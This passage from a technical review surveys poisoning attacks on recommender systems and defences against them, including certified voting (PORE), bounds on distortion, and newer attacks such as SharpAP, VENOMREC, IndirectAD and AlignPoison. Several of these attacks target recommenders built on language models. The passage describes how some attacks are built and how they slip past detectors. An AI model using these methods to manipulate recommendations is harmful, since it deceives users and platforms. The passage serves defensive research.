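|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| 200 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 300 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

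Smaller subsets allow a stronger guarantee but give each recommender less to learn from. A hundred ML-100K users supply about 8,000 training ratings, or fewer than five per film. Recommenders with so little data may also disagree more, which scatters the clean votes and lowers r. In Jia and colleagues' tests, larger subsets gave better guarantees against the smallest attacks, but these guarantees weakened faster as the number of fake users grew.

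The attacks in earlier sections were mostly too large for this guarantee. With 3 per cent fake users on ML-1M and subsets of 500, the paper's default for that dataset, fewer than one subset in a million would contain no fake users. If 1 per cent of accounts are fake, PORE can protect even one recommendation in ten only with subsets of at most about 240 users, whatever the size of the service. On a service with 100 million users, giving each user 1,000 votes from subsets of 240 would take more than 400 million models. PORE is much more practical against a fixed number of fake users, because a few dozen fake accounts among 100 million would leave almost all subsets clean, even fairly large ones.

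### Results on MovieLens

Jia and colleagues tested PORE with two base algorithms, item-based similarity and a model trained with BPR. Most of the earlier defences cannot protect plain item-based similarity, so including it is a good test of whether PORE is model-agnostic. The next table compares PORE with a single model trained on all the data when there is no attack. Each recommendation list contains ten films.

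| Dataset and algorithm | Precision, one model | Precision, PORE | Recall, one model | Recall, PORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-100K, item-based | 33.1% | 33.3% | 17.6% | 17.8% |
| ML-100K, BPR | 35.0% | 35.2% | 18.2% | 17.3% |
| ML-1M, item-based | 27.0% | 26.3% | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| ML-1M, BPR | 32.4% | 36.3% | 11.8% | 11.9% |

PORE barely reduced accuracy, and with BPR on ML-1M it raised precision by 12 per cent. Recall hardly changed in that test, so the extra correct recommendations must have gone mainly to users with many held-out films.

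These figures come from subsets of 300 users on ML-100K and 1,000 on ML-1M, while the main certified results use subsets of 200 and 500. With subsets of 300, PORE guarantees nothing against ten fake users. The difference in subset size may not matter much, because Jia and colleagues report similar accuracy without an attack for all the sizes they tried.

The certified results were similar for the two algorithms, except that BPR had higher certified precision on ML-1M. Jia and colleagues give these results only as graphs, but Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Node-aware Bi-smoothing*, give numbers for PORE with item-based similarity on ML-100K. They held out 15 per cent of each user's ratings instead of 25 per cent, which leaves fewer films for the recommender to find and lowers precision.

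| Fake users | PORE's precision | PORE's recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.3% | 17.0% |
| 3 | at least 5.6% | at least 5.0% |
| 5 | at least 3.8% | at least 3.7% |
| 10 | at least 1.5% | at least 1.8% |

Without an attack, the user really chose about two of the ten recommended films. Three fake users reduce the guaranteed number to about half a film on average, and ten reduce it to 0.15. These are lower limits, and a real attack might do far less harm. Jia and colleagues calculated the guarantees from clean data and did not run any attacks, so their experiments don't show how well the vote would resist attacks such as AUSH or MixInf.

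The PORE paper compares its guarantee with an earlier one for bagged classifiers, which predict one label for each input. Applied to recommenders, the earlier guarantee treats each film separately and requires it to get more votes than a rival that receives all the tampered votes. With one fake user and subsets of 200 on ML-100K, such a rival would have 21 per cent of a user's votes. At most three films could each exceed that share with the remaining 79 per cent. PORE's limit is eight, because it accounts for the attacker having to split the votes. PORE's certified results were substantially better on both datasets. On MovieLens-10M, which has ten million ratings, the guarantee from classifiers fell to zero with a single fake user.

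Most of PORE's computation goes into training. On the two smaller datasets, Jia and colleagues trained 100,000 models, of which about 21,000 voted on each ML-100K user's recommendations and 8,300 on each ML-1M user's. Each model took longer to train on MovieLens-10M, so they used only 1,000, with 5,000 users each. Without an attack, far fewer than 100,000 models are enough for good recommendations. The rest make the estimates of the vote shares more precise, which raises the r that PORE can certify. An operator can train the models in parallel, and could train far fewer if they want the vote without a certificate.

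### One promoted item needs only one place

The guarantee limits how much an attacker can degrade a user's recommendations overall, but an attacker promoting a single product needs only one of the N − r places it does not cover. Even if N were 10 and r were 9 for every user, the product could still appear in every user's list, giving a target hit ratio of 100 per cent.

Promotion is also easier than degradation under PORE's vote, because the attacker doesn't have to split the tampered votes. In the example with ten fake users and subsets of 100, a single target could receive up to 67 per cent of Dan's votes, while Dan's three films had 11 per cent each. One fake user might be enough to get the target onto Dan's list, because it would tamper with about 10.5 per cent of his subsets, and the tenth film on the list can have at most 8.9 per cent of the votes. The theorem has to allow for this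 worst case, but in practice one fake account would rarely make every recommender that learns from it rank the target first.

Jia and colleagues leave promotion attacks to future work and suggest looking for an upper limit on the number of genuine users who see the target item. Their theorem already gives a limit of zero when r equals N for every user, but that requires very small subsets. For example, if 1 per cent of accounts are fake and each base recommender proposes one item, a subset can contain at most about ten users.

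Letting each recommender propose ten items would help, because a film could then appear in every clean list, while the target can still get only one vote from each tampered subset. If the clean recommenders agreed completely, the target would stay out of the recommendations as long as more than half of the user's subsets were clean, which allows subsets of about 70 users. Models trained on so few people are unlikely to agree completely. The extra votes from clean lists may also explain why proposing more items gave better guarantees against one fake user in Jia and colleagues' tests, although those guarantees disappeared sooner as attacks grew.

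Smaller attacks would allow larger subsets. *IndirectAD* (2025) reports that its attack can promote an item when fake users make up as little as 0.05 per cent of the user base. At that share, the largest subsets that could keep a target out would have about 190 users with one proposal per subset, and nearly 1,400 with ten.

### Better guarantees through narrower assumptions

PORE assumes very little about the attacker or the recommender, and Jia and colleagues point out that this weakens the guarantee. For example, a fake user on ML-100K may rate all 1,682 films, even though that would equal 1.7 per cent of the genuine ratings and be easy to detect. They suggest strengthening the guarantee by limiting how many items each fake user can rate, or by using knowledge of the base algorithm.

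Lai, Zhu and colleagues, who also developed PDR, adopt a limit on ratings. Their method, node-aware bi-smoothing, makes each training set by deleting all of a user's ratings with probability a, and then deleting each remaining rating with probability b. If a fake user can rate at most k items, all traces of e fake users disappear with probability

(a + (1 − a) × b^k)^e

Like PORE, the method then trains a recommender on each training set and takes a vote. With a limit of ten ratings per fake user, it guaranteed a precision of 8.1 per cent against three fake users, compared with PORE's 5.6 per cent. Against ten fake users, it guaranteed 1.8 per cent, compared with PORE's 1.5 per cent.

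The formula helps explain why the gain isn't larger. When a is 0.9 and b is zero, all ten fake users disappear with probability 0.35. Raising b to 0.8 increases this only to 0.39 but also deletes four fifths of the remaining genuine ratings. The method also assumes a weaker attacker than PORE does. The average ML-100K user has rated 106 films, so an operator could not enforce a limit of ten ratings per user without excluding most genuine ratings, and many of the attacks in earlier sections used far more than ten.

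Using knowledge of the base algorithm looks promising for classifiers. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) studies attacks that change training labels, aimed at classifiers that each learn from a separate part of the data and then vote. It calculates how much an attack can change each classifier, and in some cases this gives stronger guarantees with 10 parts than black-box methods give with 1,000. A similar result for recommenders could greatly reduce the computation needed for certification. But each guarantee would apply to only one type of base model, so the defence would be much less general.

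For language models, *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) puts an upper limit on how many test cases an attacker with a fixed budget can affect *at the same time*. When each model learns from a separate part of the data, the attacker has to choose which models to corrupt, and the best choice for one test case may not suit another. A recommender that divided its users in this way might be able to limit how many people see a promoted item, a guarantee that PORE lacks.

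Some older guarantees cover any behaviour by fake users but apply to only one family of models. *Matrix completion with column manipulation* (2011) assumes that a few patterns of taste explain the honest ratings, as matrix factorisation does. Under suitable conditions, its algorithm provably recovers the honest users' ratings and identifies the manipulators, whichever items they rated and whatever ratings they gave. With more ratings, it can tolerate more manipulators. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (2014) treats recovering everyone's preferences as unattainable in its noisier setting. It aims only to filter proposed transactions, and guarantees how well this filtering works under general attacks.

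### Algorithms that limit distortion by themselves

PORE adds robustness to an algorithm from outside, but some algorithms already have a guarantee without it. Yan and Van Roy (2009), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, study algorithms that predict a probability for each possible rating. They call such an algorithm linear if training it on two groups of users together gives the weighted average of the distributions it would learn from each group separately. For these algorithms, they prove that

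average distortion ≤ (1/m) × ln(1 / (1 − f))

where f is the fraction of accounts that are fake and m is the number of products the user has rated. Distortion is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the predictions with and without the fake users.

To derive the bound, suppose 10 per cent of accounts are fake. The learned distribution is then nine parts honest and one part fake, so it gives any sequence of ratings at least 0.9 times the probability that the honest distribution would. The total distortion over a user's history cannot exceed ln(1/0.9), or about 0.105, so the average per rating shrinks as the history grows. Informally, each new rating makes it clearer that the user resembles the honest accounts, and the algorithm gives less and less weight to the fake ones.

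For a system that predicts likes and dislikes correctly 80 per cent of the time, the bound guarantees at least 75 per cent accuracy when one account in ten is fake, provided that users rate 21 products before they get recommendations. If half the accounts were fake, users would have to rate about 139 products for the same guarantee. The bound holds even if the manipulators coordinate and know all the honest data. However, it assumes that users rate products as the algorithm would predict from the honest data, so it is less informative about people whose tastes the algorithm models badly.

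Asymptotically linear algorithms approach this behaviour as the data grows, and nearly the same bound then holds with high probability. One example is naive Bayes, which treats the population as a mixture of groups and assumes that ratings are independent within each group. The proof for asymptotically linear algorithms is narrower because it assumes that honest and fake users both draw their ratings from fixed distributions, which rules out manipulators who tailor their profiles to the honest data.

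Nearest-neighbour methods, which predict from the most similar users, have no such protection. In Yan and Van Roy's counterexample, all honest users like odd-numbered products and dislike even-numbered ones, but each has left some products unrated. For every honest profile, the manipulators create a copy and fill in the gaps with the opposite ratings. When the algorithm predicts a user's rating of an odd-numbered product, it finds three equally large groups of neighbours:

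- honest users who rated it correctly
- fake copies of those users, which also have the correct rating
- fake copies of honest users who had not rated it, which have the wrong rating

The prediction is therefore 2/3 instead of 1, however many ratings the user has given. The root-mean-square distortion stays at 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas the limit for a linear algorithm has fallen to 0.21 after eight ratings. RVD has a similar weakness against blended profiles. PORE can give even a nearest-neighbour method a guarantee, but this guarantee limits the loss of recommended items, not the change in predictions.

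Yan and Van Roy also ran tests on Netflix ratings of 500 films. They trained on 4,000 honest users and added between 444 and 4,000 fake ones, who gave top ratings to half the films and realistic ratings to the rest. For users with long histories, a linear algorithm and naive Bayes were distorted much less than a nearest-neighbour method, and their distortion always stayed below the theoretical limit. Both also predicted ratings more accurately than the nearest-neighbour method. All three were less accurate than Netflix's own system at the time, although Yan and Van Roy had not tried to optimise accuracy.

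Like PORE, Yan and Van Roy's bounds cover overall damage, and they warn that the bounds do not protect any particular product. The same is true of the stability bound for matrix factorisation by Wang and Xu, who describe factorisation as vulnerable to general manipulators. For linear algorithms, however, the bound on total distortion implies a weak limit for each product, because the distortion of one prediction cannot exceed the total. With 1 per cent fake accounts, the root-mean-square shift in any product's prediction is at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.28 stars on a five-star scale. With 10 per cent, it is at most 0.9 stars.

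Yan and Van Roy suspect that many films have similar predicted ratings, so a shift of 0.28 stars could put a fairly popular film into many top-ten lists. The same shift would probably not be enough for an obscure film. Their linear algorithm treats every account that has not rated a film as equal evidence for all possible ratings, which keeps the predictions for obscure films near the middle of the scale. A few ratings, whether fake or genuine, barely move such a prediction, so the algorithm would also rarely recommend a little-known film that its few viewers loved.

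## Newer attacks that test general defences

PORE's certificate doesn't protect against attacks that try to get one product onto as many lists as possible, so an operator worried about these attacks has to rely on experiments. Several newer attacks are harder tests than the older ones because they either work on more kinds of recommender or reach the model through data that the defence doesn't check.

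### Fake users that work on several models

*Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* measures how much weaker an attack becomes when the operator's model differs from the attacker's surrogate. It starts from RevAdv, an optimised attack that is probably the same as Rev in the tests of VAT and PamaCF. The surrogate was WRMF, a form of MF for clicks that gives clicked items more weight than unclicked ones. On MovieLens-1M, the attack raised the share of users with a target in their top ten by 32 per cent on WRMF. The share rose by only 16 per cent on MF trained with BPR, 18 per cent on a contrastive graph model called SGL and 22 per cent on LightGCN.

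The paper's own attack, SharpAP, tries to close this gap by optimising the fake users against a surrogate that resists them:

1. Train the surrogate on the real data and the current fake users.
2. Move the surrogate's parameters a short distance ε in the direction that hurts the attack most.
3. Adjust the fake users' clicks so that the targets rise in the rankings of this altered model.
4. Keep each fake user's 38 highest-scoring items, which matches the average genuine user, and return to step 1.

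Step 2 uses the same kind of disturbance as APR, but to help the attacker instead of the defender. It adds one gradient calculation per round, so an attacker can add SharpAP to most optimised attacks with little extra computation. The next table shows the percentage of genuine users who have at least one of five target items in their top 20 recommendations, with 1 per cent fake users (about 60 accounts).

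| Model | No attack | RevAdv | RevAdv with SharpAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF (the surrogate) | 6.1 | 7.4 | 7.8 |
| MF trained with BPR | 2.9 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| LightGCN | 4.2 | 4.9 | 6.4 |
| SGL | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

SharpAP barely improves the attack on the surrogate model but improves it considerably on other models. Compared with no attack, RevAdv reached about 45 more people on LightGCN, and SharpAP reached about 135 more. SharpAP also improved the attack when LightGCN was the surrogate. However, the figures for WRMF and BPR in that test match those in the table above to the fourth decimal place, so one of the two pairs may be a copying error.

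The paper's explanation for the transfer is weak. Its proof assumes that the real model's parameters lie within ε of the surrogate's, and ε was 0.05. But reversing the sign of every number in an MF model leaves its predictions unchanged, so even two training runs of the same model can produce parameters that are far apart. There is even less reason to expect LightGCN's parameters to be close to WRMF's. Perhaps the disturbance merely stops the fake users from exploiting quirks of one trained surrogate.

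These attacks are also mild in absolute terms. Unpopular target films reached only 0.9 per cent of LightGCN's users under SharpAP, compared with 0.5 per cent without an attack. In the tests of TCD and RVD, which used star ratings from the same dataset, attacks often put unpopular films into more than 90 per cent of lists. Success against SharpAP here therefore does not show that a defence could cope with those stronger attacks.

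### SharpAP against three defences

The paper tests three defences on MovieLens-1M: PCA detection, which deletes suspected fake users, APT, which adds artificial ones, and PamaCF, which disturbs embeddings during training. In one set of tests the attacker wants to reach women (1,705 users) and leave men (4,309) alone. The measure is

D@10 = the share of women with a target in their top ten − the share of men with one

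If 5 per cent of women and 2 per cent of men have a target in their lists, D@10 is 0.03. The five targets came from the 20 per cent of the catalogue most popular with women, so D@10 is above zero even without an attack. The table gives the results for RevAdv with SharpAP.

| | MF trained with BPR | LightGCN |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.0112 | 0.0351 |
| Attack, no defence | 0.0362 | 0.0626 |
| Attack, PCA detection | 0.0254 | 0.0591 |
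| Attack, APT | 0.0279 | 0.0574 |
| Attack, PamaCF | 0.0234 | 0.0522 |

PamaCF lowers the score by 35 per cent on MF but only 17 per cent on LightGCN. Taken at face value, these figures mean it is about half as effective on LightGCN as on MF.

Most of that difference comes from the starting points. The attack added 0.0250 to MF's score and 0.0275 to LightGCN's, and PamaCF removed 51 per cent of the addition on MF and 38 per cent on LightGCN. When SharpAP was attached to a different attack, DADA, PamaCF removed less on MF (38 per cent) than on LightGCN (43 per cent). (These percentages use the undefended models' attack-free scores, since the paper gives no attack-free scores for PamaCF.) So PamaCF carried over reasonably well between the two architectures, but it left about half of the attack's effect on both.

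D@10 is a flawed measure of defence because it also falls if more men see the target. The tests of an attack on all users avoid this problem. In those tests, PamaCF cut the share of users with a target in their top ten from 1.81 to 1.46 per cent on MF (a 19 per cent reduction) and from 2.59 to 2.16 per cent on LightGCN (17 per cent). APT cut it by 15 per cent on MF and 2 per cent on LightGCN. The defence tables do not report variation between runs, so APT's small effect on LightGCN could be due to chance.

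A model-agnostic defence can still protect one model much better than another. PCA detection lowered D@10 by 30 per cent on MF but by only 6 per cent on LightGCN. It runs before training, and the fake users in both columns come from the same kind of surrogate, so it should delete much the same accounts whichever model the operator trains next. The fake users it missed must therefore have helped the attack more on LightGCN.

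PamaCF had the best result of the three in all 12 tests that included SharpAP, which covered three underlying attacks, two models and two goals. But in 11 of the 12, the attack with SharpAP was more successful against PamaCF than the same attack without SharpAP was against no defence. On LightGCN, for example, RevAdv with SharpAP reached 2.16 per cent of users despite PamaCF, while RevAdv alone reached 1.86 per cent with no defence.

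SharpAP achieved this without being designed to evade any of the three defences. In the paper's plot of LightGCN's users, RevAdv's fake users form tight clusters, while SharpAP's are scattered among the genuine users, which would make SharpAP's harder to detect. The scattering seems to be a by-product of optimising for transfer.

### Poisoned reviews and photographs

All the defences so far check for signs of poisoning in ratings or clicks, or in what a model learns from them. *VENOMREC* (Guan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) attacks recommenders that also use an item's text and image. Its main target is VIP5, which feeds both into a small language model that generates the recommendations. The attacker controls 0.1 per cent of users, or about 39 accounts in the paper's Amazon clothing data, and can post reviews and images from them.

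The attack first averages the embeddings of best-selling items in the target's category. It then finds the words and image regions that most affect how a public model combines text and picture, and alternates between changing a few words and changing the image slightly to move the target's embedding towards the best-sellers' average. Fake histories alone put an unpopular target into 27 per cent of users' top 20. Separate changes to text and image raised this to 56 per cent, and coordinated changes raised it to 72 per cent. The published method changes the numerical image features that the recommender uses, and producing a photograph with exactly those features would be harder.

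Guan and colleagues tried three defences. The table shows their results on the clothing data with worked examples in the model's input, measured as the percentage of users who saw the target.

| Defence | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6 | 26.0 | 71.70 |
| Filter on user histories | 11.4 | 25.9 | 71.74 |
| Text normalisation | 14.8 | 30.0 | 71.00 |
| Removal of rare words | 10.0 | 24.3 | 68.20 |

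The filter is an autoencoder trained on clean histories. It describes each history by features such as its length and the popularity of its items, and removes histories it reconstructs badly. It made no difference to the attack. The filter couldn't have caught the altered content, which it doesn't examine, but fake histories also contributed to the attack, so it probably missed most of those too.

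The target appeared in more people's top five recommendations with text normalisation, which converts words to lower case and strips punctuation, than with no defence. Removing rare words helped a little. Neither defence changes the image, and the tests included none that does.

PORE's guarantee could in principle extend to this attack. With 39 fake accounts among 39,387, about 61 per cent of random subsets of 500 users would contain none of them. But the proof assumes that a subset without fake accounts contains none of the attacker's data. That would be true if leaving out an account also removed its reviews and photographs, but not if a fake user's review became part of the product description that every base recommender reads. The operator would also have to fine-tune thousands of language models, one for each subset.

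Recommenders that read content do not reliably resist ordinary fake histories, although Guan and colleagues argue that they tend to. In their own results on the toys data, adding the target at random positions in the controlled users' histories put it into 6 per cent of top-20 lists. With a larger version of the same language model, the same attack on the same data put it into 95 per cent, almost as many as the coordinated attack. Even a larger model of the same type therefore needs its own tests.

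### Attacks that use a second item

Two other attacks promote the target by tying it to an item that people already like. *IndirectAD* uses a surrogate model to pick a trigger item that is likely to be easy to promote, then creates fake users who choose both the trigger and the target. With WRMF as the surrogate, the attack also worked on two autoencoders. On Amazon book data, with ten fake accounts, the target reached 1.14 per cent of a chosen group of similar users on WRMF and 0.76 per cent on each autoencoder, up from zero before the attack.

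The success is easy to overrate. The published percentages for this group are all multiples of 0.0952, which suggests it contained about 1,050 people. If so, ten fake accounts reached 12 of them. That is a real effect for so few accounts, but most sellers would not profit from it unless it scaled up.

*AlignPoison* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) attacks generative recommenders, which give each item a short code and use a language model to write the code of the item a user will want next. The attack adds fake histories that end with a popular item (the trigger) followed by the item being promoted (the target), so the promotion works mainly on people who have just chosen the trigger. In a test on Amazon industrial supplies data, with fake histories making up 1 per cent of the data, random histories that ended in the target raised the rate at which it appeared in these people's top ten by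 0.1 percentage points, compared with 43.3 points when the trigger was inserted just before the target.

AlignPoison then queries the recommender to choose better items to place before the trigger. It favours short sequences of commonly recommended items after which the trigger already ranks well. With 0.5 per cent fake histories, the gain was 36.7 points, compared with 22.7 for the best older method. In one example, a metal clamp went from outside the top 50 to first place for a user who had just chosen a digital caliper.

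A target hit ratio averaged over all users could hide most of the attack's effect. If 1 per cent of users had just chosen the trigger, a gain of 36.7 points among them would add less than 0.4 points to the overall ratio. Recommendation accuracy for everyone else barely changed, so to detect the attack an operator would have to check the target's exposure separately after users choose each popular item.

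Both papers test only detectors, and both include Fraudulent Action Propagation (FAP), which starts from suspicious actions and spreads suspicion through the links between users and items. With its threshold set to flag 1 per cent of genuine users, FAP caught between 0 and 1.2 per cent of AlignPoison's fake users, about the same as flagging accounts at random. A second detector measures how far a history lies from normal ones inside the model. It separated AlignPoison's histories from genuine ones less well than it separated those from a bandwagon attack.

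Against IndirectAD, FAP scored an AUC of at most 0.22. AUC is the probability that a random fake user is rated more suspicious than a random genuine one, so 0.5 is chance, and FAP usually rated the fake users as less suspicious. Reversing its scores would give an AUC of at least 0.78, so FAP's scores do distinguish fake users from genuine ones, but rank them in the wrong order.

*IndirectAD* also tests a simple detector that scores each profile by how often its pairs of items occur together in the whole dataset. Its AUC was 0.72 when every fake user chose both the trigger and the target. When only 30 per cent did, the AUC fell to 0.61, but the attack also succeeded on fewer targeted users, 0.40 per cent instead of 0.74 per cent. Even an AUC of 0.72 would be of limited use for finding ten fake users among about 11,000, because far more than ten genuine users would look at least as suspicious.

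A similar check might work better on AlignPoison, whose targets come from the least popular fifth of the catalogue. If the operator counts ordered pairs of items, an obscure item that suddenly follows the same bestseller in many histories should stand out. Zhang and colleagues do not try this and leave a systematic study of defences to others.

### What shared test libraries compare

Defences are hard to compare partly because each paper prepares its data, attacks and models differently. *RecAD* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) presents a software library to fix this. The library holds datasets, attacks, recommenders and defences in a common format, and lets the user set how much of the data the attacker can see.

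RecAD defines a defence as a method that takes poisoned data and returns a filtered dataset. PCA detection fits this definition, but PamaCF and RVD don't, because they change how the model trains or recommends. The six defences RecAD compares are all detectors, and it scores them by how well they separate fake users from genuine ones. It tests them against random attacks, segment attacks (which give high ratings to items similar to the target) and three attacks based on neural networks.

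Detection rates varied widely. PCA found none of the fake users in the random and segment attacks and at most 5.7 per cent in the others. It also missed nearly all the random profiles in Hidano and Kiyomoto's tests. FAP caught 97 per cent of fake users in the segment attack but 18 per cent in AIA, one of the neural attacks. BayesDetector, the best of the detectors that learn from labelled examples, caught about 90 per cent in all five attacks.

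Even these comparisons are unequal, because the tests had different proportions of fake users. The published precision and recall figures imply that about 39 per cent of users were fake in the labelled detectors' tests, compared with about 5 per cent in the tests of PCA and FAP. At the same error rates, BayesDetector's precision would fall from 91 per cent to about 15 per cent if 1 per cent of users were fake. Some of FAP's figures for the random attack are also inconsistent, since a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.65 cannot give the combined score of 0.97 in the table.

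Detection scores also don't reliably predict what users see. Wang and colleagues plot the attacks' success on MovieLens-1M before and after PCA filtering. At K = 10, the neural attack Legup went from the most successful attack to the least, although PCA had caught only about 6 per cent of its fake users in the detection tests. Comparisons of defences should therefore include retraining the recommender on the filtered data and measuring the target hit ratio.

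The library is more useful for checking whether an attack works. On MovieLens-1M, the random attack lowered the targets' presence in top-50 lists from 3.0 to 2.3 per cent, so a defence tested against it there has no successful attack to stop. AIA raised their presence to 4.6 per cent on the same dataset, and from almost nothing to 43 per cent on Amazon video games.

*Towards Robust Recommendation* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) presents another library, ShillingREC, with common attacks and recommenders. The paper's evaluation covers basic attacks and recommenders, so it is more useful for identifying vulnerable models than for choosing defences to protect them.

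### Combinations that nobody has tried

Of the four papers on new attacks, only the SharpAP paper tests defences that change training, and it tests them only on MF and LightGCN. Adding an autoencoder would broaden those tests, and *IndirectAD* shows that fake users optimised on WRMF can affect an autoencoder. None of the four papers tests trimmed losses, TCD, VAT, RVD or PORE.

Testing RVD against SharpAP would be particularly informative. RVD did worst against blended profiles, which probably lie close to genuine users, and SharpAP's fake users also seem to lie close to genuine users. If RVD failed this test, its good results on four types of model would reflect the seven attacks used in those tests more than the strength of the defence.

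The largest gap in these tests is adaptive attacks. The closest these papers come is a version of IndirectAD in which fewer fake users choose both items, making the pair harder for the co-occurrence detector to spot. SharpAP would be easy to adapt to PamaCF because it already retrains a surrogate in every round and could use PamaCF for that training. GCoAttack did the equivalent with TCD and largely defeated it on MovieLens-1M, but VAT held up in its one adaptive test, so it is hard to predict how PamaCF would do.

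Some defences, such as RVD, are hard to attack in this way. Optimising against RVD exactly would mean repeating its extra training for every user in every round, about 6,000 times per round on MovieLens-1M. But a sample of a few hundred users might be enough to guide the design of the fake profiles, so the computation required deters researchers from testing RVD this way more than it would deter a determined attacker.

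Jia and colleagues ran no promotion attacks against PORE, so even ordinary ones would be informative. Running SharpAP or IndirectAD against the vote would show how often recommenders trained on data that includes a few fake accounts actually recommend the target item. The experiment would take fairly little compute, since it would not need the 100,000 models behind the certificate.
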